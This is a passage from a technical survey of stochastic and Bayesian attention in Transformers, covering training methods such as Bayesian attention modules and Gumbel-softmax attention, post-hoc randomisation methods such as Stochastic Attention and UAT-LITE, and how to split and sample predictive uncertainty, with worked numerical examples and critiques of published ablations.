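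Computing the expected log-likelihood takes a lot of computation in a real network. Deng and colleagues approximate it by running the output layers once on the mean row, as deterministic attention would. They describe this baseline as necessary for adequate training.

Reparameterisation needs no baseline because it differentiates through the sampled attention weights. REINFORCE uses only the log-likelihood computed with those weights, while reparameterisation also uses the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight.

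Fan and colleagues attribute the poor results of hard attention in their image captioning experiments to high gradient variance. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Their hard attention model reached a perplexity of 7.38 when trained with single draws and 7.37 when trained by summing over all positions, which removes the sampling noise. Replacing the prior with a q that used the translation reduced perplexity to 6.17, even with single draws. With a good baseline, the loose bound therefore raised perplexity more than the sampling noise did. REINFORCE also did slightly better than a reparameterised approximation to the categorical draw, which reached 6.51 and was sensitive to one of its settings.

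### Bayesian attention modules

Bayesian attention modules use reparameterised draws and a prior that depends on the input. For the Weibull version, one training update goes as follows:

1. Each layer draws its unnormalised weights S from Weibull distributions with means exp(φ) and a fixed shape k, then normalises them and computes its output. The queries and keys of the next layer therefore depend on the draw.
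2. A small network computes a gamma prior for the same unnormalised weights from the keys alone.
3. A formula gives the divergence between the Weibull and gamma distributions.
4. After the last layer, the network subtracts the total divergence, multiplied by a weighting factor, from the log-likelihood of the correct output. Backpropagation then updates the main network and the small prior networks together.

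Fan and colleagues leave the queries out of the prior so that it represents the general importance of each position. In captioning, the keys come from regions of the image and the query comes from the caption so far. A face may matter for most captions, whatever the next word is. The query then adjusts this general importance for each word.

Steps 2 and 3 use unnormalised weights because a normalised row of Weibull variables has no convenient density. Using them makes the bound somewhat looser. Multiplying every S in a row by ten leaves the attention weights unchanged but can change the divergence, so the objective penalises the row's overall scale, which does not affect the output.

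For a Weibull with shape k and scale λ, and a gamma prior with shape α and rate β, the divergence is

γα/k − α ln λ + ln k + βλΓ(1 + 1/k) − γ − 1 − α ln β + ln Γ(α),

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Suppose k = 10, α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, so that the prior mean α/β is 7. If exp(φ) is also 7, the divergence is 1.94. It rises to 2.16 if exp(φ) doubles and to 2.08 if it halves. It can't fall to zero by changing the score, because a Weibull with k = 10 is much narrower than this gamma.

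Since k is fixed, the only part of the formula that depends on the score is −αφ + β exp(φ). The divergence therefore pulls the average weights towards the prior but does not affect their relative spread, which depends only on the hand-chosen k. For their translation model, Fan and colleagues set β to 0.000001. This makes β exp(φ) negligible at ordinary scores, so the divergence pushes each score up in proportion to α. Raising every score in a row equally would not change its attention weights, so the divergence in effect favours positions with a large α.

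In a network with several layers, the total divergence has no formula, because the distributions in each layer depend on the draws before it. But once the earlier layers have made their draws, the next layer's divergence does have one. Fan and colleagues prove that the total is the sum of these terms, averaged over the earlier draws:

KL = Σ over layers of E[KL(q(S_l | earlier draws) ‖ p(S_l | earlier draws))].

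The draws already made in the forward pass give an unbiased estimate of this average.

The factor on the divergence is meant to rise gradually, so that the network can start fitting the data before the prior takes full effect. Fan and colleagues describe it as increasing from a small value to one, but their pseudocode sets it to 1/(1 + exp(−ρt)), where t counts updates from zero, so it starts at 0.5. With ρ = 0.2, one of their settings, it passes 0.99 after 23 updates, so the schedule as written has almost no gradual phase. They omit the gradual increase when they fine-tune pretrained models.

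### The ablation on the prior

Fan and colleagues compared priors on node classification, in which the network labels each node of a graph, for example by assigning a topic to each paper in a citation network. Nodes attend only to their neighbours. A fixed prior has the same parameters for every input, while a contextual prior is computed from the keys. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

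| Attention | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 83.00 | 72.50 | 77.26 |
| Random, no divergence term | 83.39 | 72.91 | 78.50 |
| Lognormal, fixed prior | 83.24 | 72.86 | 78.30 |
| Lognormal, contextual prior | 83.34 | 73.04 | 78.76 |
| Weibull, fixed prior | 83.48 | 73.18 | 78.50 |
| Weibull, contextual prior | 83.81 | 73.52 | 78.82 |

The Weibull version with a contextual prior is best on all three graphs. It beats the fixed prior by about 0.3 points each time, which is roughly the standard deviation between runs. Each test set has 1,000 nodes, so the gap is about three nodes.

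The settings in the paper's appendix weaken the comparison. On Cora, the lognormal version with a contextual prior has σ = 10⁻¹⁵. Noise this small disappears when a computer rounds to the single precision usual in neural networks. The prior's standard deviation is 10¹⁵, so wide that the divergence has practically no gradient with respect to the scores. This version is therefore effectively deterministic, yet it scored 0.34 points above the deterministic baseline. That gap is as large as the apparent benefit of the contextual Weibull prior, and it must come from something other than random weights or the prior, such as chance or a difference in implementation.

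The fixed Weibull prior on Cora also has almost no effect on the scores, because its α is 10⁻¹⁵ and its β is 10⁻¹⁰. That row is therefore weak evidence on whether a fixed prior of reasonable strength would help. The baseline is also random during training, since the graph network already applies dropout to 60% of its normalised attention weights. I think the ablation is consistent with a small benefit from the contextual prior, but it does not establish one.

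### Bayesian attention belief networks

Zhang and colleagues use gamma priors that form a hierarchy, because the keys that set each layer's prior depend on the weights drawn in earlier layers. In practice, these priors have the same form as the contextual gamma prior in Bayesian attention modules. The main change is that the shape k of the variational distribution depends on the input.

The vector h that helps to set k comes from a chain of small layers called the deterministic upward path. The chain has one small layer for each attention layer, and it runs from the last attention layer to the first before the network draws any weights. The stochastic downward path then runs from the first attention layer to the last. At each layer, the network combines h with the current scores to set the Weibull parameters, then draws the weights.

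The design is based on a sampling procedure for an older model, the gamma belief network. In that procedure, the upward pass carries information from the observed data to the hidden variables, and the downward pass carries information from the prior. Zhang and colleagues describe their two paths the same way and say the upward path carries the likelihood information. But their upward path starts from the first layer's scores, which contain no information about the label in a classification task.

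Because k is no longer fixed, the divergence also affects the spread. For a gamma prior with shape 1 and a Weibull with the same mean, the divergence is zero at k = 1 and about 1.7 at k = 10. This increase counteracts the likelihood, which usually improves as k grows and the weights become less noisy.

Training can start from a deterministic checkpoint by keeping the pretrained query, key and value projections, adding the small layers for the prior and the upward path, and fine-tuning everything on the ELBO. The expected unnormalised weights are initially almost identical to the pretrained ones because the upward path's direct contribution to the Weibull scale has a coefficient of 0.000001.

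An ablation on visual question answering, where the network answers questions about photographs, removed the upward path's two contributions separately. Removing its contribution to k reduced accuracy from 66.92% to 44.62%, probably because k then equals exp(φ), which can be very small. At a score of −2, the mean unnormalised weight is 0.135, but that mean comes mostly from rare, very large draws. Zhang and colleagues limit their noise to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, which at this score rules out any draw above about 0.006. The network would then train with weights near zero. If it made its predictions with the expected weights, as their language models do, it would be tested with much larger ones. The upward path prevents this by keeping k from getting too small. If this explanation is right, a simple lower limit on k might work as well, but the ablation does not include one.

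Removing the contribution to the scale reduced accuracy only to 66.78%, but the share of answers that were either right and confident or wrong and unconfident fell from 72.21% to 69.99%. A term with a coefficient of one millionth seems unlikely to have this effect directly. It may keep the scale from reaching zero, where the logarithm in the divergence is undefined, or the difference may be variation between runs.

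### A variational distribution without the label

In the translation example, the posterior was 0.33, 0.57 and 0.10. Suppose the output for the same input is instead another French word, which has probability 0.4, 0.1 or 0.1 depending on the source word. The posterior is then about 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03. A variational distribution that doesn't use the output must give the same probabilities in both cases, so it can't match both posteriors.

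Bayesian attention modules and belief networks compute the approximate posterior q from only the queries and keys, because the output is unknown at test time. The trained network can therefore sample attention weights from q when making predictions, and it needs no second network to read the output. Deng and colleagues use such a network only in training and predict with the prior.

Zhang and colleagues argue that q may still approximate the posterior because the input conveys information about the output. This argument is most convincing when the input nearly determines the output, as with a clearly positive film review, and weakest for ambiguous inputs, where uncertainty matters most. In translation and captioning, the queries also contain the words generated so far, so q uses part of the output, though not the word it is helping to predict.

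The Bayesian interpretation has a further problem when neither q nor the prior uses the label. A sufficiently flexible prior could then match q, which would make the divergence zero and leave only the expected log-likelihood under a distribution that does not use the label. This is the same kind of bound as in hard attention. The prior in Bayesian attention modules can't match q because it doesn't receive the queries, so the divergence measures how much the queries change the weights. Penalising this divergence may be useful regularisation, but it doesn't bring q closer to the posterior for a particular label.

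The objective is still valid because it is a lower bound on the log-likelihood when the network predicts by averaging over draws from q. But since q is computed without the label, its spread is better understood as a learned prediction about the weights than as the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. Leaving out the label did not obviously hurt accuracy, as Fan and colleagues report slightly better translations than Deng and colleagues on the same data.

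### Hierarchical stochastic attention

*Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* (Pei, Wang and Szarvas, 2021) trains random attention with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to drawing one position. The method adds noise g = −ln(−ln u) to the logarithm of each position's probability, where a separate u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each time. It then divides the totals by a temperature τ and applies a softmax, so gradients can pass through. Choosing the position with the largest total would give an exact draw from the categorical distribution, but would block the gradients.

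For attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and u values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the totals are 0.01, 0.64 and −1.94. The second total is the largest, so the exact draw is position two.

| Temperature τ | Resulting row |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002, 0.998, 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.62, 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.29 |

At a low temperature τ, each row puts nearly all its weight on one position, while at a high temperature the weights are nearly even and vary little between draws. τ therefore acts much like k in the Weibull design. The noise in the logarithm of each unnormalised weight has a standard deviation of about 1.28/τ, but its longer tail is towards high values, whereas the Weibull's is towards low values.

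The method makes two Gumbel-softmax draws in each head. In the first, with temperature τ₁, each key attends to a small set of learned vectors called centroids. This draw gives random weights over the centroids, and their weighted average replaces the key. The query then attends to these new keys through the second draw, with temperature τ₂, and the layer uses the resulting weights to average the original values. The centroids group similar keys together, so the first draw adds randomness to which group a key belongs to.

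Pei and colleagues added the first draw because the second alone was not enough. On film reviews, the single-draw version was 82.6% accurate at τ = 1 and 87.4% at τ = 40, but raising the temperature reduced its accuracy on customer reviews, which it had not trained on, from 67.9% to 63.8%. With both draws, at τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 20, accuracy was 87.6% on film reviews and 67.1% on customer reviews. The evidence for the extra draw comes mainly from these reviews, because on a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the single-draw version did better on familiar data, and the difference on unfamiliar data was well within the reported spread.

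They also prove that two nearby keys get similar weights over the centroids if both keys receive the same noise. This condition is needed because even identical keys can get different weights from separate noise draws. The proof does not bound how far the random attention departs from deterministic attention.

Training does not require a prior over the attention weights. Pei and colleagues' stated objective is the log-likelihood of the correct label, and they present the ELBO as background. Without a prior, the amount of noise depends largely on the two temperatures, which they tune by hand. *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification* (2024) later applied the method to stars whose brightness varies.

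### How training fails

The most visible failure is a "not a number" value, which results from an undefined operation such as taking the logarithm of a negative number. It spreads through the gradients to the parameters and ends the run. Fan and colleagues found that this happened easily when they drew attention weights directly from a Gaussian. They present this as a test of Bahuleyan and colleagues' method. According to Deng and colleagues, however, that method randomises the layer's output, which can validly be negative.

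Fan and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated the whole divergence from samples. With the settings of the earlier example (k = 10, α = 0.7, β = 0.1), a one-draw estimate for a single weight has a standard deviation of about 0.8. Summed over the 19,200 weights of the six-layer Transformer, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 110, which can obscure a log-likelihood of a few units. The closed formula removes most of this noise.

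Collapse to the prior is harder to notice because training continues normally. The signs are a divergence close to zero and weights that barely change with the query. Deng and colleagues saw a similar problem with Dirichlet weights, which drifted towards a uniform distribution when training started from random parameters. Even when they first trained the model without the separate variational distribution and added it later, the entropy stayed at 2.02, compared with 1.24 for deterministic attention, and translation was worse.

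Fan and colleagues blame this on noisy gradients through the Dirichlet distribution. But Deng and colleagues also tried the logistic-normal distribution, which is the same family as the normalised lognormal, and it did not solve the problem. Easy reparameterisation therefore can't fully explain why Bayesian attention modules succeed, and their much weaker priors may matter as much.

In *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) show that Dirichlet attention can be trained. They compute gradients by changing a parameter slightly and working out how far the draw must move to stay at the same percentile. Their prior follows the deterministic row, so the divergence acts only on how concentrated the weights are, whereas in Bayesian attention modules it acts only on which positions they favour. Accuracy was slightly lower than the deterministic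 network's, at 96.8% against 97.1% on labelling parts of speech and 97.4% against 97.9% on recognising handwritten digits. Random parameters were much harder to train than random attention weights in this setting. When they put a Gaussian distribution on the network's parameters instead, accuracy on the digits fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

The opposite failure is for the variance to collapse to zero, so that repeated runs on the same input give nearly identical outputs. Hard attention tends towards this because its bound is loose. In Bayesian attention modules, a large k can have the same effect. Fan and colleagues tuned k separately for each language task, from 5 to 2,000. At k = 5, the standard deviation of the unnormalised weights is about 23% of their mean, but at k = 1,000, which they used for three of the ten language tasks and for visual question answering, it is about 0.13%.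 Any improvement on those tasks is therefore unlikely to come from the randomness of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues restricted their noise to fix one problem but kept the divergence formula for the full Weibull, so the formula no longer matches the distribution they sample from. If the full Weibull matched the prior exactly, the formula would give zero, while the true divergence of the restricted draws would be −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 per weight. Much of this error may be constant and so have no effect on the gradients. But the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so its value is not a safe basis for comparing models.

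## Adding randomness to a network that is already trained

Two methods from 2026 keep the trained parameters fixed and make attention random only at prediction time. Stochastic Attention, by Yadav and colleagues, draws positions at random from the softmax row. UAT-LITE, by Hossain and colleagues, turns dropout back on and uses the resulting noise to adjust the attention scores.

### Drawing positions from the softmax row

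Stochastic Attention draws ν positions from each row of attention weights, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities, and averages the values at those positions. Suppose a row is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the values are 10, 20 and 40, and ν = 10. One pass might draw the first position six times, the second three times and the third once. The weights for that pass are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output is 16. Another pass might give weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and an output of 12.

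If π is the deterministic row, the drawn weights average to π, and their covariance is

(1/ν) × (diag(π) − ππᵀ).

A position with weight w therefore has variance w(1 − w)/ν. In the example, the first weight has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.145. A Dirichlet distribution with the same mean row has the same covariance if its parameters sum to ν − 1, so ν = 11 matches the Dirichlet with parameters 7, 2 and 1. Unlike weights drawn from a Dirichlet, these weights are always multiples of 1/ν and can be exactly zero. With ν = 10, the third position gets no weight in about 35% of passes.

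If o is the deterministic output and v_j is the value at position j, the variance of the output is

(1/ν) × Σ π_j (v_j − o)².

With the values 10, 20 and 40, the variance is 85/10 = 8.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.9. If the values are 14, 16 and 20, the output is still 15, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.6. With the original values and a row of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.0. The spread is therefore large only where attention is divided among positions with different values.

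This pattern changes with the input without any tuning, which Yadav and colleagues count as an advantage. But it is useful only if errors tend to be larger when attention is divided. The spread is almost zero when a layer puts nearly all its attention weight on the wrong position, and large when a layer correctly averages three different readings.

### Why the average shifts in later layers

The random output of one layer averages to the deterministic output when the layer's inputs are fixed. This is not true of the whole network because later layers are nonlinear. In the earlier example, the later layers respond only to an output above 18. About 12% of draws exceed 18 when ν = 10, and well under 1% do when ν = 100.

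The next layer also computes its queries, keys and values from the random output, so its softmax row changes from pass to pass. The average of those rows may differ from the deterministic row. In the weather model Yadav and colleagues tested, the error of the averaged forecast was 17% lower at ν = 100 than at ν = 9. A small ν therefore gives more spread but moves the average further from the forecast the network learned to make. One ordinary pass still gives the deterministic forecast.

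### Fitting ν to held-out errors

Yadav and colleagues choose ν by comparing two distances on examples that the network did not train on. R is the distance from the deterministic output to one random output, and Z is the distance from the deterministic output to the true value. They pick the ν that minimises the average of (R − Z)². If the deterministic output is 15, the random output is 13 and the true value is 19, then R is 2, Z is 4 and (R − Z)² is 4.

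For each example, the expected contribution is the variance of R plus the squared difference between the mean of R and Z. The squared difference term matches the size of the random deviations to the size of the errors. The variance term favours narrower draws, which matters when the output is a single number. If the errors and the deviations are both Gaussian with mean zero and unrelated across examples, the objective is lowest when the standard deviation of the deviations is 2/π, or about 64%, of the standard deviation of the errors.

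The search procedure largely avoids this bias because it matches averages over batches of examples instead of minimising the objective directly. It models the average deviation as a power of ν. In a single layer, the deviation is proportional to 1/√ν, so if ν = 10 gives an average deviation of 6 and the average error is 3, the procedure would set ν to 40. For the whole network, it estimates the power from trial runs. On the weather model, the procedure gave ν = 8.93 and direct minimisation gave ν = 9.0. This agreement is unsurprising because a forecast for the whole globe is a long vector whose distance from the deterministic forecast varies little between passes. The two methods might not agree when the output is a single number.

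Yadav and colleagues also fitted a separate ν for each of the weather model's 8 layers and 128 heads, instead of one for the whole network. The heads' values ranged from 5 to 14, but the forecasts were no better calibrated than with a single ν, and fitting took more than ten times as long.

The method can't make the spread larger than it is at ν = 1, where it becomes hard attention. When the network predicted wine quality from chemical measurements, its typical error was 79% of the standard deviation of the quality scores. Matching the errors would have required more spread than the rows could supply, and the fitted ν was 1 on all 20 splits of the data. The objective also ignores the direction of errors, so a network that always forecasts 3 too low would get a spread of about 3 on both sides of its forecast, with no correction to the forecast itself. Because the objective measures distances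 between numbers, classification needs a different definition of error.

### Damping scores with dropout noise

UAT-LITE works with classifiers from the BERT family. It runs the network ten times with dropout on. For each token, it measures the standard deviation across passes of every entry in the embedding (the vector that represents the token before the first attention layer), and averages these into one number, u. It then multiplies the attention scores by exp(−λu), where λ is 0.5 by default. The attention softmax and the rest of the network run as usual. To make the prediction, UAT-LITE averages the ten outputs before applying the final softmax.

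Since u comes from the same passes that make the prediction, each pass uses an estimate computed from the passes before it. In the first pass, u is zero. The second pass also runs without damping, because there is only one earlier sample per token and a single sample has no spread. With ten passes, the last eight use damping, and the later ones have better estimates. With three passes, which Hossain and colleagues also tested, only the last uses damping. Every layer and head within a pass uses the same values of u.

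The method's effect depends on which token's u it uses. Suppose exp(−λu) is 0.8 and the scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which give the running example's attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

- **Query-only**, the default, multiplies the whole row by the factor for the token doing the attending. The scores become 1.56, 0.55 and 0, and the attention weights 0.63, 0.23 and 0.13.
- **Key-only** gives each score the factor for the token it refers to. If only the first token is uncertain, the attention weights become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13.
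- **Value-only** leaves the row alone and shrinks the uncertain token's value. If that is the third token, its value falls from 40 to 32, and the output from 15 to 14.2.

Two further variants combine these. Hossain and colleagues found that the key-only variant sharply reduced accuracy on one of three tasks, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and chose the query-only variant as the default because they judged it the best balance. This default flattens the attention rows of unstable tokens regardless of whether the tokens they attend to are stable, so it doesn't match the paper's description of the method as reducing the contribution of unstable tokens.

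Key-only is closer to the description, but it fails when scores are negative. Subtracting 2 from every score gives −0.05, −1.31 and −2 and leaves the attention weights at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the third token is uncertain, its score shrinks from −2 to −1.6, and its attention weight rises from 0.10 to 0.14. At a score of zero, uncertainty has no effect. Query-only avoids this problem because it shrinks every score in the row by the same factor, which always flattens the row, whatever the signs.

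Hossain and colleagues call the exponential factor equivalent to an additive penalty because the logarithm of the new score is the logarithm of the old score minus λu. This argument holds only for positive scores, since negative numbers have no real logarithm. Subtracting λu from the score itself would reduce an uncertain token's weight whether the score is positive or negative.

### What the dropout noise measures

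A larger concern is that u may be unrelated to missing knowledge. UAT-LITE applies dropout to embeddings at a rate of 0.1, which sets each entry to zero one time in ten and otherwise divides it by 0.9. An entry of size e then has a standard deviation of e/3, so with enough passes u should approach a third of the average size of the token's entries. A rare drug name that the network had seen five times would get the same u as the word "the", seen a million times, if their entries were equally large on average.

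Hossain and colleagues ran several checks for whether u might reflect scale. They found almost no correlation between u and the length of the embedding. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because BERT normalises embeddings just before dropout, so their length varies little. If they measured length before normalisation, they measured a different quantity from the one the noise acts on.

They also multiplied all embeddings by 0.5, 2 or 4. Attention patterns barely changed, but the ranking of tokens by u correlated only 0.10 to 0.23 with the original ranking. Multiplying every embedding by the same number shouldn't change which tokens vary most, so much of the ranking is probably noise from using only a handful of dropout draws.

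The best evidence for u is its rank correlation with the uncertainty of the network's output, which was about 0.4 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the passage task, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.17, depending on the measure of output uncertainty.

Another check compared two definitions of u, the average standard deviation and the total variance. They gave identical results to four decimal places on all four measures and both tasks. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But total variance adds up hundreds of entries, so at the same λ it should damp the scores far more, unless the software rescaled it. The identical results suggest that the definition of u did not affect the predictions in this test.

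The damping may also be weak in normal use. If embedding entries have an average size of 0.5, u is about 0.17 and the factor is 0.92, which lowers the first weight in the running example only from 0.70 to 0.68. Even so, UAT-LITE had lower calibration error on two of three tasks than dropout at the same rates without damping. Flattening every row by the same amount might have the same effect, but Hossain and colleagues do not report a control that tests this, so it is unclear whether u matters.

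### Comparison with plain dropout

The simplest way to randomise attention weights is to apply dropout to them, as many Transformers do in training. At a rate of 0.1, dropout sets each weight to zero with probability 0.1 and otherwise divides it by 0.9. This leaves each weight's average unchanged, but the row no longer sums to one. If dropout removes the first weight, the other two become 0.22 and 0.11, and the output is 8.9, below all three values.

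The table compares the standard deviation of the output under Stochastic Attention and dropout.

| Row | Values | Stochastic Attention, ν = 10 | Dropout at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 10, 20, 40 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 14, 16, 20 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 15, 15, 15 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 10, 20, 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Dropout adds noise even when all the positions have the same value, because the spread of the noise depends on the size of the values and not on the differences between them. Stochastic Attention is therefore better justified for finding inputs on which the evidence conflicts. Dropout has the advantage that a network trained with it has learned to work with this noise.

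UAT-LITE's extra step has less support. In Hossain and colleagues' results, ordinary dropout throughout the network, with the same number of passes, had lower calibration error than UAT-LITE on all three main tasks. The version of ordinary dropout that did worse used UAT-LITE's dropout rates, which go up to 0.3, compared with the 0.1 normally used to train BERT. Few experiments separate attention dropout from dropout elsewhere. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) identifies this gap and varies the two separately across 19 models.

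### Decoder language models

Most current chatbots use decoder language models, which generate text one token at a time. UAT-LITE leaves these models to future work. Yadav and colleagues tested Stochastic Attention on a decoder, but that model forecasts time series.

Turning dropout on is harder to justify for these models because many never trained with it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) explains that large models usually see their training data only once and so overfit little. In its experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, training without dropout improved results on later tasks. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) turned dropout on in a model's upper feed-forward layers when answering commonsense questions. A rate of only 1% reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 67.5%, while adding small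 random numbers instead gave 70.8%. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) uses attention dropout in decoder models, but to add variety for reinforcement learning rather than to estimate uncertainty.

*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASMI, a method that randomly switches off attention heads but keeps the attention weights fixed. After the model writes its answer normally, ASMI rescores that answer 40 times. In each run, each head in one layer has a 0.15 probability of being switched off. ASMI measures disagreement between the runs at each token as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the runs give two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.37. If every run gives 0.5 and 0.5, the result is zero, although the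 average prediction is the same. The main version also discounts disagreement between similar words, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

Kim and colleagues expected this to work when the model must find the answer in a supplied text, because attention carries that information, but not when the model recalls a fact from its parameters. They tested four models with a score that measures how well uncertainty picks out bad answers, where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. On conversational questions about a passage, ASMI's main version scored 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.45 to 0.53 for the simple probability of the answer. On trivia questions without a passage, the simple probability did at least as well as ASMI for all four models. These results fit the prediction, but there were exceptions, such as a set of short reasoning puzzles on which ASMI scored 0.27 with Llama 2, compared with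 0.58 for the simple probability.

TokUR, a 2025 method, adds noise to "attention weight matrices", meaning the parameters that produce queries, keys and values. It therefore represents uncertainty about those parameters and only indirectly about attention weights.

A larger group of methods reads the fixed attention weights of an ordinary run and adds no randomness:

- RAUQ, by Vazhentsev and colleagues, uses the observation that in a few heads, attention to the previous token tends to drop when the model makes an error. According to *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), it picks the head in each layer with the most attention to the previous token. It then blends each token's probability with the confidence carried over from the token before, weighted by the attention between them.
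- UQAC, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, traces attention backwards from the final answer to find the reasoning tokens that fed into it, and estimates confidence from those.
- van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's row is from uniform and trains a simple classifier to predict from this whether the answer is correct. The running row scores 0.30, an even row 0, and a row with all its weight on one of three positions 1.10.
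- *Gaokerena* (2026), which presents a Persian medical language model, adopts a small trained network by Shelmanov and colleagues. It reads the attention weights and token probabilities and predicts whether each claim in the text is supported or fabricated.

These methods use the attention weights as evidence about the answer, without measuring uncertainty about the weights themselves. The last two need labelled examples to learn how to interpret that evidence. All of them take much less computation than repeated passes, and randomness doesn't clearly improve on them. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, ASMI's main version scored higher than an entropy-based form of RAUQ in seven of the 12 settings with a supplied text, lower in four and the same in one.

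### When to retrain

Adding randomness to a trained network works best when the network already predicts accurately. Stochastic Attention needs only some held-out data and a search for one number, and its random weights in each row stay centred on those the network learned. Replacing the attention operation is riskier. Yadav and colleagues replaced the softmax in their pretrained weather model with Pei and colleagues' hierarchical version and fine-tuned it. The correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal fell to 0.784, compared with 0.968 for the deterministic model. The same replacement was competitive on smaller tasks where every network was trained from scratch. Bayesian attention belief networks reduce this risk when they start from a pretrained network, because their expected unnormalised weights start very close to the old ones.

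Retraining is necessary when the spread must reflect information that the deterministic network never computed, such as the noise levels that Heo and colleagues' network learns to set for each patient. Stochastic Attention, by contrast, gives the same spread in a layer to any two inputs with the same attention rows and values. Retraining also makes sense when the deterministic network is too inaccurate for its own rows to supply enough spread, as with the wine data, since a better network would also improve the predictions. If the only goal is for stated confidence to match accuracy on familiar data, temperature scaling is worth trying before adding randomness or retraining, because it needs only one fitted number and no repeated passes.

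## Making predictions, and the effect on accuracy and cost

A network with random attention weights can make a prediction in two ways. In a mean pass, it replaces every unnormalised weight with its expected value and runs once. It can also make many sampled passes, each with newly drawn weights, and average the resulting probabilities. The mean pass takes far less computation, but it can give a different answer and does not measure how much the output varies.

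### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

Suppose a network answers a yes/no question using two positions. The first position alone would give a score of +4 and has an attention weight of 0.8. The second alone would give a score of −4 and has a weight of 0.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), converts the score into a probability of "yes".

The mean pass averages the scores first, which gives 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 and a probability of about 0.92. If each sampled pass instead picks one position at random, 80% of passes give a probability of 0.98 and 20% give 0.02, so the average probability is about 0.79.

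In Deng and colleagues' terms, soft attention computes the first number and latent alignment the second. Which is more appropriate depends on the task. If the positions are two sentences of a film review, both are relevant to the verdict, so blending them makes sense. If they are two people a pronoun might refer to, only one is relevant, and 0.79 better reflects the information the network has.

The gap is much smaller when each draw is a blend close to the mean row. With Weibull weights and k = 10, averaging many sampled passes in this example gives about 0.914, while the mean pass gives 0.917. With k = 1,000, the difference is less than a millionth. But small gaps can add up over many layers. In Yadav and colleagues' weather model, averaging 19 sampled passes lowered the forecast's correlation with observed departures from normal from 0.968 to 0.957.

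A mean pass can also fail if the network was not trained on blended rows. Deng and colleagues found that networks trained with latent alignment performed badly when they made predictions with soft attention. Switching from soft attention in training to an average over single positions at test time reduced performance only slightly. The first switch probably failed because the output layers had learned to process one source word at a time, and a mixture of several words was unlike any input they had received in training.

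### Splitting the uncertainty

Comparing sampled passes can separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction. Each pass may spread probability over several answers, or each may give one answer a high probability, but the answer differs between passes. The usual measure of this disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction (the total uncertainty) minus the average entropy within a pass. Kim and colleagues use this measure when they switch off attention heads.

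| Case | Average probability | Total uncertainty | Average within a pass | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of passes give 0.98, 20% give 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Every pass gives 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| One mean pass gives 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.29 | Unknown |

Researchers often call the within-pass part aleatoric and the disagreement epistemic. That reading requires the random weights to represent limited knowledge, which is disputed.

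For numerical predictions, variance replaces entropy. Suppose half the passes predict 14 and half predict 16, and each also predicts a noise variance of 4. The predictions have a variance of 1 around their average, so the total variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The networks that Yadav and colleagues tested output only a number, with no noise variance. Their method sets the spread between passes to match the size of past errors, so that spread represents the total uncertainty, and there is no separate within-pass part to subtract.

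### How many passes are enough

The standard error of an average over S independent passes is the standard deviation between passes divided by √S. In the yes/no example, the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.39, so the average has a standard error of about 0.09 after 20 passes and 0.04 after 100. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,500 passes. If the standard deviation were 0.05, 25 passes would be enough to reach the same standard error.

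Too few passes can also miss disagreement completely. Two passes pick the same position 68% of the time, which makes the measured disagreement zero. Ten passes all agree about 11% of the time, and 20 passes about 1%. Zhang and colleagues used 20 draws when they measured uncertainty in visual question answering.

The minimum number of passes for a prediction interval depends on the coverage required. Yadav and colleagues used 19 passes for the weather model and took the range from the lowest to the highest forecast as a 90% interval. If the true value behaves like one more draw, it is equally likely to fall below all 19 forecasts, above them all, or in any of the 18 gaps between them, so it lies within the range 18 times in 20. A 95% interval of this kind needs 39 passes. More passes make the estimate steadier but do not change the amount of randomness in each pass.

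With hard attention and a single attention layer, the network can compute the average exactly, so sampling is unnecessary. Deng and colleagues also tried keeping only the five largest attention weights and rescaling them to sum to one. For their best model, perplexity rose from 6.08 to 6.42, but translation quality did not change. The discarded positions apparently affected word probabilities more than word choice.

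They doubted their approach would work for Transformers, because the best translation models of the time computed the equivalent of 150 attention rows per translated word. Sampled passes don't require enumerating every combination of positions, because their error depends on how much the output varies, not on how many weights are random.

### Accuracy on language tasks

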